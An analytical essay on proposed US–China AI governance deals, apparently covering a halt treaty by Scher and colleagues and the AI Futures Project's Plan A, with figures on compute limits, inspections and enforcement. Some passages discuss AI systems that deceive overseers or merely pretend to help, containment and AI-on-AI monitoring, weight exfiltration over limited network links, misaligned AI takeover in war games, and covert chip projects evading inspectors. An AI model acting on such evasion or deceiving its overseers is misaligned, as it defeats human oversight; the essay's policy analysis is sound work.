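Giving each superpower a veto makes the treaty easier for both to accept, but it weakens challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The council must approve each one, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the book's website, has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. Neither superpower could veto an inspection under that version, but both would have to give 13 other countries a say in who entered their most sensitive sites. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch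 Plan, which also asked it to give up a veto.

The two-member version partly makes up for the veto by giving each superpower all the information the technical body collects. Each would also keep its own spies and satellites and draw its own conclusions if the other refused an inspection.

Taiwan also complicates a treaty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

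### The limits on chips and training

The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Needs no permission |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
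| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Must go on a register within 120 days and stay in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The owner of a larger cluster could keep it for permitted work. The technical body could also allow bigger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

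The limit on unregistered clusters is meant to make the training ban hard to break in secret. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, 10²³ in six months and 10²⁴ in five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. They get about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. On either estimate, someone with an unregistered cluster could secretly do training that should have been monitored, but would need years to reach the banned level.

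A cheater could go faster by linking several small clusters. Ten linked clusters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months on the first estimate and about ten weeks on the second. The draft therefore counts chips as a single cluster if they work together on a job or have fast connections between them. The latest revision also limits a cluster's total memory, but inspectors would still have to find the chips to enforce these rules.

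The rule on older models is a compromise. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone could download many of them. Although copies already downloaded could not be recalled, the treaty could forbid large upgrades to them.

### How far below the frontier the ban would fall

The ban would begin at the same level as MAGIC's, below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI counts about 30 such models by 2025. Companies often keep the figures for their newest models secret, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that frontier training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that has continued since GPT-4, the largest training runs now use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, over a thousand times the limit.

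Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because improving methods keep increasing what the same compute can achieve. They compare the treaty to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap warships they had already built. The AI treaty would be gentler on companies, which could keep selling their existing models but could not train successors at anything near the present scale. Much of the investment in new data centres would lose its purpose. They accept that the treaty would hurt the industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead.

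### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on compute does little if researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The technical body could lower the limits in response, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The table shows how long the draft's limits would stay useful at different rates of progress.

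| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a system that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 10²⁴ | Time until the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold (the estimate above) | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 7 years |
| 1.2-fold | 25 years | 15 years |

An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so at the threefold rate, home computers would need monitoring one or two years after single H100s did. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try. A halt of several decades is therefore possible only if governments can slow research to a small fraction of its usual pace.

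Steady progress would give some warning that limits on chips were failing, but a breakthrough might not. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

The draft would restrict research on four subjects: better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which projects to allow under supervision and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

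### Can governments police ideas?

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a halt last. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone discovers it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publication from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but later dropped the case. A ban on AI research would affect far more people, because many more ordinary businesses benefit from better training methods than from bomb designs.

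Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. A wider group of about 70,000 people attends the top AI conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

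A few hundred people are easy to watch if governments know who they are. But researchers' own governments could sit in on the interviews, which would discourage anyone from revealing a state-backed violation. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice while working on a different approach to AI.

The treaty's monitoring would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is a greater threat to freedom, because a superintelligence under human control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a deal that regulates chips and leaves most research alone.

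### Enforcement against members and outsiders

Once the council approved a challenge inspection, the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Members could keep both under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join.

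If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or there was no time for them, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions" against them. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not seize territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as aggression.

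This resembles MAIM, but with several improvements. Limits on chips and FLOP would replace a vague red line around automated research, and inspectors would provide some of the evidence. The attacker would also have halted its own AI development, so its rival would have less reason to see the attack as an attempt to win the race.

The promise not to retaliate would be very hard to keep. Washington would agree in advance to accept a Chinese strike on an American data centre if the evidence was credible and the strike proportionate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but China would have a veto there. Countries outside the treaty would not have made this promise, so attacking one with nuclear weapons would be as dangerous as it is now.

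Scher and colleagues also consider the opposite objection, that their treaty is too lenient because it leaves so many chips in existence. A country could expel the inspectors and start training at once. At the earlier rate, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, well before the treaty's 36-hour deadline for acknowledging a complaint. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than nine months, which would give other countries time to act. But if better algorithms had cut the compute needed to a tenth, other countries would have only about a month.

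Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend this warning time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided that the benefits of existing AI were worth the extra risk, provided governments had strong inspections and were willing to enforce the rules. They also mention a safeguard that their draft leaves out, in which the United States and China would each hold a switch that could permanently disable the other's large clusters.

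### Lifting the halt, or leaving it

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to carry out the development. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, aims for a slowdown of about ten years.

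Amending the treaty would require the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so either could keep the halt in place after the other thought it was safe to resume development. If China expected to fall behind once development resumed, it would have a reason to keep judging the safety evidence inadequate. The United States could then accept the delay or withdraw from the treaty.

A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would still face protective actions if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms might deter a small country, but a superpower that had decided to leave would be unlikely to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation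 Treaty.

### Would a government that doubts the danger sign?

Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will that the treaty now lacks. MIRI adds that support for a policy often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. But leaders could understand the argument that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and still think it was wrong.

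Under the pause formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whether a government prefers a mutual halt depends heavily on its estimate of the risk. A government that sees a 10% chance of losing control prefers a halt if losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. Many people would consider human extinction that bad. A leader who put the risk at one in a thousand, or expected a loss of control to be damaging but survivable, could reasonably refuse to sign.

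Scher and colleagues answer that a halt would also reduce other dangers, including war, mass unemployment and terrorists' use of AI, so governments might support it for those reasons. But a government concerned mainly about jobs or terrorism could look for a remedy that did not give up decades of medical and economic progress. Fear of a decisive American lead is a more plausible motive for Beijing. A halt would prevent the United States from using its huge advantage in compute to gain such a lead, but Washington would be reluctant to agree for the same reason.

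The two governments could also work toward the treaty in stages. They might begin with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks, then set up hotlines, report their most powerful systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. They would test ways of checking chips before they accepted binding limits. A government could take the early steps without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and it might learn enough from them to change its mind.

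The draft works best if governments stop development before AI can do much of the research itself. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models probably could not contribute substantially to developing superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. But if AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, companies may be running such systems before the two governments finish the early stages. The draft would ban the use of those systems for prohibited research but would not ban the systems themselves. Inspectors would then have to monitor how existing models were used, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than monitoring training and perhaps impossible.

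## Plan A: a jointly regulated slowdown

Plan A would let AI keep improving at a pace that the United States and China set together, whereas a halt treaty would hold AI near its present level until governments agreed that it was safe to continue. The AI Futures Project published the plan in July 2026 as a scenario, AI 2040, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The scenario assumes that the United States makes wise decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, describes it on Astral Codex Ten as a wish list rather than a prediction. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of and concedes in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that events would never follow it exactly.

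In the story, the president elected in 2028 has five options, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours:

- Plan D: American companies race at full speed.
- Plan C: the United States regulates its companies, but slows them by no more than its few months' lead over China.
- Plan B: the United States does the same and also tries to hold China back, for example by sabotage.
- Plan S: governments shut AI development down.
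- Plan A: the two countries slow down together and inspect each other's work.

The scenario includes short stories about Plans B, C and D. In each, talks with China fail because Washington won't let China check what American companies are doing. Under Plan A, Washington agrees to those checks.

| When | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments make the deal and stop AI development for about six months while they set up monitoring |
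| 2030 | Development resumes in data centres that both can inspect |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at about the level of the best human experts and put AI to work on alignment |
| About 2040 | They give some powers of government to AI that they are confident is aligned, and superintelligence follows |

### Why each government would sign

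In the scenario, a series of alarming incidents convinces Washington that it has lost control of events. Analysts warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage, so the President proposes joint regulation. Kokotajlo offers two more arguments to American officials who doubt that AI would escape control: a president or chief executive who commanded the first superintelligence might become a dictator, and countries that expected to be at that person's mercy might start a war.

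China has similar worries and is also losing the race, so Alexander thinks an enforced tie would suit it. Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout, so the two countries would not be exactly tied. But China could see American research as it happened, and could object or retaliate before the United States gained a decisive lead. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would instead have to trust American promises after the United States had won.

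Kokotajlo admitted in the July interview that Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. He expected them to refuse a deal as long as they held both views. They might change their minds after more incidents, or once they realise that American chips will keep the United States ahead. He guessed that Washington was less likely than Beijing to want a deal, because the country in the lead finds it easier to believe that all is well.

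One commenter under the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor, when a deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer could still weaken the leaders who would have to sign it. The reply was that these leaders would be in much greater danger if the United States built superintelligence first. That is a good argument for leaders who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives other leaders little reason to sign.

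Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to do the same. He argues that China would take the request more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices, and that the rules would do some good even if the talks failed. Chinese companies might catch up, but he expects the effect to be small because they copy so much from American ones.

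In the Plan A scenario, the deal begins in 2029, about a year before the intelligence explosion would otherwise happen. In its November 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. On that forecast, a deal with the same one-year margin would have had to begin in 2026, three years earlier than in the scenario.

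### Moving the chips into monitored data centres

The two governments start by controlling sales of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they do.

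Next, inspectors look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the manufacturers' customer records should lead to many of the others. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of the chips.

Each country then moves its chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment has a lead time of one to two years, so a six-month pause is long enough only if engineers start work well before the deal.

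Some of these data centres would do research and training. The others would serve customers, could run only approved models, and would keep most conversations private. American and Chinese companies would still own and run them, and each government would regulate its own companies. Kokotajlo says the misconception that bothers him most is that Plan A would create a global regulator.

Other countries join over the next year or two, and the group becomes known as the Consortium. They accept the same rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes them as something close to observers, so the United States and China would still make the main decisions.

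### Publishing the research

The most unusual part of Plan A is "total research transparency". Companies would have to publish nearly everything their researchers can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders could also pay to run their own experiments on the newest models. Model weights, customer data and some of the training data would stay secret.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, explains why outside scientists would want AI companies' research to be public. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify in advance how each question it asked AI companies was relevant to that risk. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, the companies could redact whatever they liked, and for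 months only a few METR employees could discuss what they had learned. If the research were public, any scientist could follow up an unexpected finding.

Publication would also make it harder for a company or government to give a model secret loyalties, because outsiders could see how it was trained. And it would give companies less reason to take risks to get ahead of competitors. At present, a company might develop a model that reasons in a form people cannot read, because it fears that a competitor will do so first. If it had to publish the method at once, it would gain much less from doing so.

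The METR staff member admits that the world's most powerful companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, but Kokotajlo wanted more because he considers bad decisions by regulators the plan's greatest danger.

### A ceiling that both countries raise together

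When development resumes, both governments limit how capable a model may be, and they raise the limit together and by the same amount. They try to get most of the progress from larger training runs rather than new methods, because a government can take chips away if the deal fails but can't make people forget an algorithm. Kokotajlo also suspects that a bigger version of a familiar model is less likely to go wrong than a new kind of model.

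The governments would often disagree about what was safe. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company working on AI that keeps learning on the job, which might defeat existing safety techniques. American scientists would notice from the published research, and the US government would ask the Chinese government to stop the work. If the Chinese regulator thought the work was fine, the United States could threaten tariffs or other penalties and, in an extreme case, the destruction of Chinese data centres. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and objects that the plan has no procedure between arguing and destroying each other's most valuable investments.

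Another commenter on the launch post worried about slower failures. In the commenter's scenario, an Indian company publishes too little about a new technique that makes its model slightly smarter. The American agency in charge has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it acts, companies in several countries have copied the technique. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow the discovery of better methods by more than half. That seems a fair guess, since regulators would have to judge thousands of small changes, each fairly harmless alone.

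### Stopping near the human level

In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capability, which by then is at about the level of the best human experts. The AI Futures Project thinks AI at this level would be capable enough to do most of the world's research but still weak enough for people to contain. If that turned out to be wrong, the governments would have to stop at a lower level.

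Containment matters because nobody would yet know whether these systems were aligned. Guards would search people entering and leaving the data centres. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor each model and report anything suspicious to people, and testers would keep trying to break the defences. Alexander adds that the network connections would be so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades. That would require much slower connections than the limit of about one megabyte a second that the project has suggested for research data centres. At that speed, someone could smuggle out a trillion-parameter model, or about two terabytes, in 23 days if they managed to disguise it as permitted data.

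The contained systems would then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem in a decade. But a billion AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast would do 100 billion years' worth of work in a year. They might, for example, replace today's models with a new kind and prove how it would behave. This work would be useless if the systems only pretended to help, so the first task would be to make them honest enough to trust with the rest.

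A growing supply of chips would also help here, because companies could use the safest design for an AI even if it needed ten times as much compute as the most efficient one. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

By 2036 or 2037, these AI systems would leave only 8% of Americans with paid work. The government would pay everyone a dividend, rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The economy would grow so fast that the rivalry could restart. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, Alexander calculates, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would increase ninefold in a decade. The Consortium would therefore use tradable compute permits to cap growth at one doubling a year, and confine the fastest-growing industries to zones that every member could monitor.

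### Handover, then superintelligence

Around 2040, once the governments are very confident that their AI is aligned, they would give it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but the AI would control the nuclear weapons and could refuse an unjustified order to launch them. It would also stop coups and keep either country from breaking the deal.

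Plan A resembles the plan in AI 2027 to replace each country's AI with a jointly designed one that enforces a treaty. Both plans require each government to prove to the other that the AI controlling its weapons is aligned. Plan A would give them about ten years of open research to produce that proof, whereas the governments in AI 2027 have almost no time and rely on AI systems that deceive them.

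Superintelligence follows soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the story. With aligned AI protecting the peace, people could wait until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure. The pause before the handover could also last indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment.

### How much could a cheater hide?

The AI Futures Project assumes that each country will hide as much as it can. For one branch of the scenario, it worked out how China might build a covert project under a hydroelectric power station, including how China would get the chips there and how much electricity they would need. Half a million H100s with their cooling would draw roughly 700 megawatts, so a dam would be a natural place to hide them.

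The team assumes this covert project has about half a million H100-equivalents. It expects the world to have about 200 million by the start of 2029, with half of them doing AI research, so the declared projects would have about 200 times as much research compute as the covert one. If the hidden chips are 1.5% of China's total, China has about 33 million.

Smuggling estimates provide a test of that 1.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The manufacturers' records would not show where those chips ended up. By 2029 the median estimate of 660,000 would be only 2% of a stock of 33 million. But if smuggled chips still made up a third of the total, as Epoch AI thinks they did in 2025, there would be 11 million, and inspectors would have to find more than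 95% of them to reduce the hidden share of the stock to 1.5%. Many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would come across them. Even so, a hidden share of 1.5% looks optimistic unless the United States cuts smuggling sharply before the deal.

A cheating country's hidden chips would then make up a shrinking share of its compute. Suppose a country hides 1.5% of its chips, and its declared compute grows a hundredfold while the hidden stock stays the same. The hidden share falls to 1.5 ÷ (9,850 + 1.5), or about 0.015%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take a little over four years.

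The hidden stock would stay the same only if almost no new chips were diverted. After a hundredfold increase, diverting one new chip in 6,500 would double the hidden stock. Auditors in the factories would therefore need to be far more accurate than the inspectors who searched for the original 1.5%. However, one commenter observed that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, so a covert project that could not get new ones would shrink.

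### Would published research help the hidden project?

The hidden chips would keep their computing power even as their share of the world's compute fell, and better algorithms, which the covert project could take from published research, would let them do more each year. One reader of the scenario calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to finish what the open race would have done in one. The AI Futures Project answered that the covert project would have far less compute, and that Plan A favours larger training runs over new algorithms partly to limit what the covert project could copy.

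The team guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under total transparency. It puts the leakage at about 47% if auditors published only redacted reports while researchers came and went freely, and at about 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside sealed sites and could send nothing out.

On these guesses, half a million hidden chips would have to become 200 times as effective to match the 100 million that were doing research in 2029. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and 67% of that progress leaks, the hidden chips would become 3^0.67, or about 2.1, times as effective each year. They would catch up in about seven years.

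| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Research public | Redacted reports | Researchers sealed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (no slowdown) | 7 years | 10 years | 34 years |
| 1.7-fold (half the pace) | 14 years | 21 years | 69 years |
| 1.2-fold (a sixth of the pace) | 43 years | 62 years | 208 years |

The table leaves out anything the hidden project discovers, which would shorten these times. It also assumes that improvements work equally well on a small number of chips. One commenter thought about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, much of what leaked would be of little use to a small project. With those reservations, the table supports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade, but only if regulators slow algorithmic progress by about half, which is the most the commenter with the Indian example thought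 they could manage.

Kokotajlo has a more general answer to people who fear covert projects. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the leading companies could do it in a few months with the chips they have now, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. This is a strong argument against preferring the race to Plan A, but it helps less in choosing between Plan A and a deal that keeps the research secret.

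The project also hopes that new technology will expose cheaters. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* prioritizes reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that could examine private records without revealing them. In the scenario, such tools make everyone very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. One author put the chance of getting lie detectors this good at about two in three if AI stopped at the level of top experts.

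### The case for secrecy

The sharpest criticism of publishing everything came from a commenter who proposed nearly the opposite. Under this proposal, researchers would need security clearances, sharing advanced methods without permission would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would be constantly present in each other's laboratories. The commenter feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom the commenter quoted, thinks tens of thousands of groups might then be able to build superintelligence.

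The commenter also doubted that companies would do less research if they had to publish it. Google published the design of the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The AI Futures Project has partly conceded this point. Another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

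One of the authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to tighter restrictions if governments had the will to impose them. A third commenter pointed out that secrecy would not protect the two governments from each other, since each would have officials in the other's laboratories. Both would learn of any breakthrough, and either could secretly use it. The original critic accepted that this would probably still end in disaster, and said secrecy would mainly help by delaying the breakthrough.

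The AI Futures Project guesses that sealing researchers in would keep a covert project from catching up for almost five times as long as publication would. But this would cut thousands of people off from the outside world, perhaps for years, and outsiders could not check their safety claims. A milder version, with redacted reports, would lengthen the time by only about 40%, by the same guesses. That gain is modest given the loss of public scrutiny, so the AI Futures Project's preference for openness is reasonable unless governments are prepared to seal researchers in.

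Secrecy has one advantage that does not depend on these guesses. Governments could still decide to publish the research later, whereas publishing it would be irreversible. Some of the published research might also help people improve powerful models they had already downloaded.

### Why a decade?

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for trying to finish in a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to fall apart. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A covert project might reach superintelligence after ten years or more. Better chips and algorithms would eventually put dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory. During each year of delay, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen without advanced AI to help prevent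 it.

How much the first reason matters depends on how fragile the deal is. A deal with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting 50. At 10% a year, those chances fall to 35% and 0.5%. Two or three arms treaties are too few to show which rate is closer to the truth.

Supporters of a longer halt see no need to choose its length now. Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date, and its council could decide when to lift the halt after seeing the evidence on safety. Some commenters would leave the biggest decisions to wiser people in the future. One hoped that in a hundred years the United States and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Another wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence, for example through genetics. A co-author of the scenario replied that raising everyone's intelligence substantially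 would take at least 40 years, and that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very clever.

The AI Futures Project worries that a council could put off the decision for too long. One author imagined a halt in 2040 in which talks on how to restart AI development drag on while a covert project is only a few years from automating AI research. No other project would be able to match it. Under Plan A, the declared projects could speed up to stay ahead.

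The critic who had proposed the longer halt answered that governments could destroy many existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another. A covert project would run out of working chips, and the critic thought spies were more than 70% likely to find it. Even if it built a very capable AI, that AI would have no robot factories or huge data centres to take over, whereas under Plan A there would be many of both. One of the authors accepted that this proposal might be as good as Plan A or better.

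Destroying the factories would also largely stop hardware from improving, but anyone with a few computers could still develop new algorithms unless governments restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Alexander thinks stopping technical progress completely might take measures that look authoritarian.

A long halt also achieves little if nobody uses the time well. In about two of the AI Futures Project's ten or so war games based on Plan A, the governments limited compute without opening up the research. After several years they had made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. A halt that bans new models could face a similar problem, because alignment researchers would have only existing models to study.

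Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would favour something much closer to a full halt if he became convinced that governments could keep a deal stable for decades. He would want a faster plan if even ten years would mean simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world.

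## What happens if the Plan A deal breaks down

Under Plan A, both countries would keep building data centres for about a decade. If the deal collapsed during that time, they could use the new chips to race to superintelligence much faster than they could have without the deal. The AI Futures Project therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the compute that the other has added since the deal began. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

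### Two ways to destroy a rival's chips

Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and would use both. With the first, every new American chip would stop working unless it kept receiving a code from China, and every new Chinese chip would need a code from the United States. Either government could then shut down the other's new data centres without hurting anyone, but engineers might find a way around the codes.

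The second method is cruder and harder to cheat. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its in a country such as Canada. If the deal failed, each government could send troops to seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before the troops arrived. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington, though he admits it still could.

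A country that openly broke the deal would be trying to race ahead with its enlarged stock of compute. If its rival could destroy its new data centres, the cheater would be left with roughly the compute it started with and would have gained little. The cheater would retaliate, so the rival would lose its own new data centres too. Kokotajlo wants an attack to bring a loss that large so that no government destroys data centres over a tariff, but a government that expects to lose its independence might still attack.

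The threat does less to deter secret cheating, because Washington would be unlikely to wreck both countries' data centres over a small hidden site. In its story about a covert Chinese effort, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of that effort winning the race undetected at under 10%. A reader of its blog replied that Beijing might still gain, because the deal would slow the Americans whether or not the covert effort succeeded. That gives China a reason to sign the deal and cheat a little.

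The plan also depends on the host countries. Friedman objects that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both are sovereign states. Kokotajlo would choose other hosts if these refused. He expects several countries to volunteer, since they could ask for money, a share of the data centres, and access to what happens inside them. The hosts would also gain the power to destroy the chips, so they would be parties to any crisis.

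### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the new data centres could make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous than the race Plan A is supposed to prevent. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the data centres to wooden towers that a city builds to study an approaching fire.

From about 2030, Plan A would hold back software progress while compute kept growing. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and about 100 times as much again by 2040. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of G, the explosion is therefore about G^0.7 times faster. The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

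| Deal collapses at the start of | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 times | 4 months |
| 2032 | 25 times | 38 days |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours |

The last row extrapolates the rule a long way, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and something other than compute might determine its speed. But the objection holds even if the explosion takes two weeks rather than hours, because that would still leave almost no time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo similarly estimates that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033.

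Unused algorithms would accumulate along with compute. Companies would publish new algorithms that governments then judged too dangerous to use, and a country that left the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another was about to start one, and therefore reason to start first.

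Kokotajlo believes a collapse would leave the world no worse off than without a deal, because scientists would have learned more about alignment in the meantime. But he assumes governments would probably destroy the new compute, and Davidson doubts they would.

### Would anyone go through with it?

Davidson first questions whether a violation would be detected in time. Plan A's public research logs should reveal one quickly, but a cheating government could use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. If the rival took several days to notice, the cheater might already have copied its improved models and methods to somewhere safe. Limits on the data centres' network connections would help. At the speed limit suggested by the AI Futures Project, copying out a large model would take 23 days, longer than the whole intelligence explosion in 2033. But the limits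 would do little to stop a government copying out a new algorithm, which would fit in a very small file.

The cheater might also disable the shut-off codes in advance and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from going near its own data centres. The arrangement becomes more complicated once a third power catches up. If Europe put half its data centres within reach of the United States and half within reach of China, neither could destroy all of them alone, so the United States could not stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

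Davidson worries most that leaders would be able to destroy the data centres but decide not to. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would also stop them from punishing a cheat, and Plan A depends on their willingness to do so.

Suppose a government counts domination or an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100 points, and the destruction of its own data centres as a loss of 20. If the government would lose its data centres by destroying the cheater's chips, but would certainly prevent the disaster, it should act once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 20%. As the economy comes to depend on AI, the loss of the data centres might grow to 60 points, which would raise the threshold to 60%. If destroying the chips also had only a three in four chance of preventing the disaster, the threshold would be 80%.

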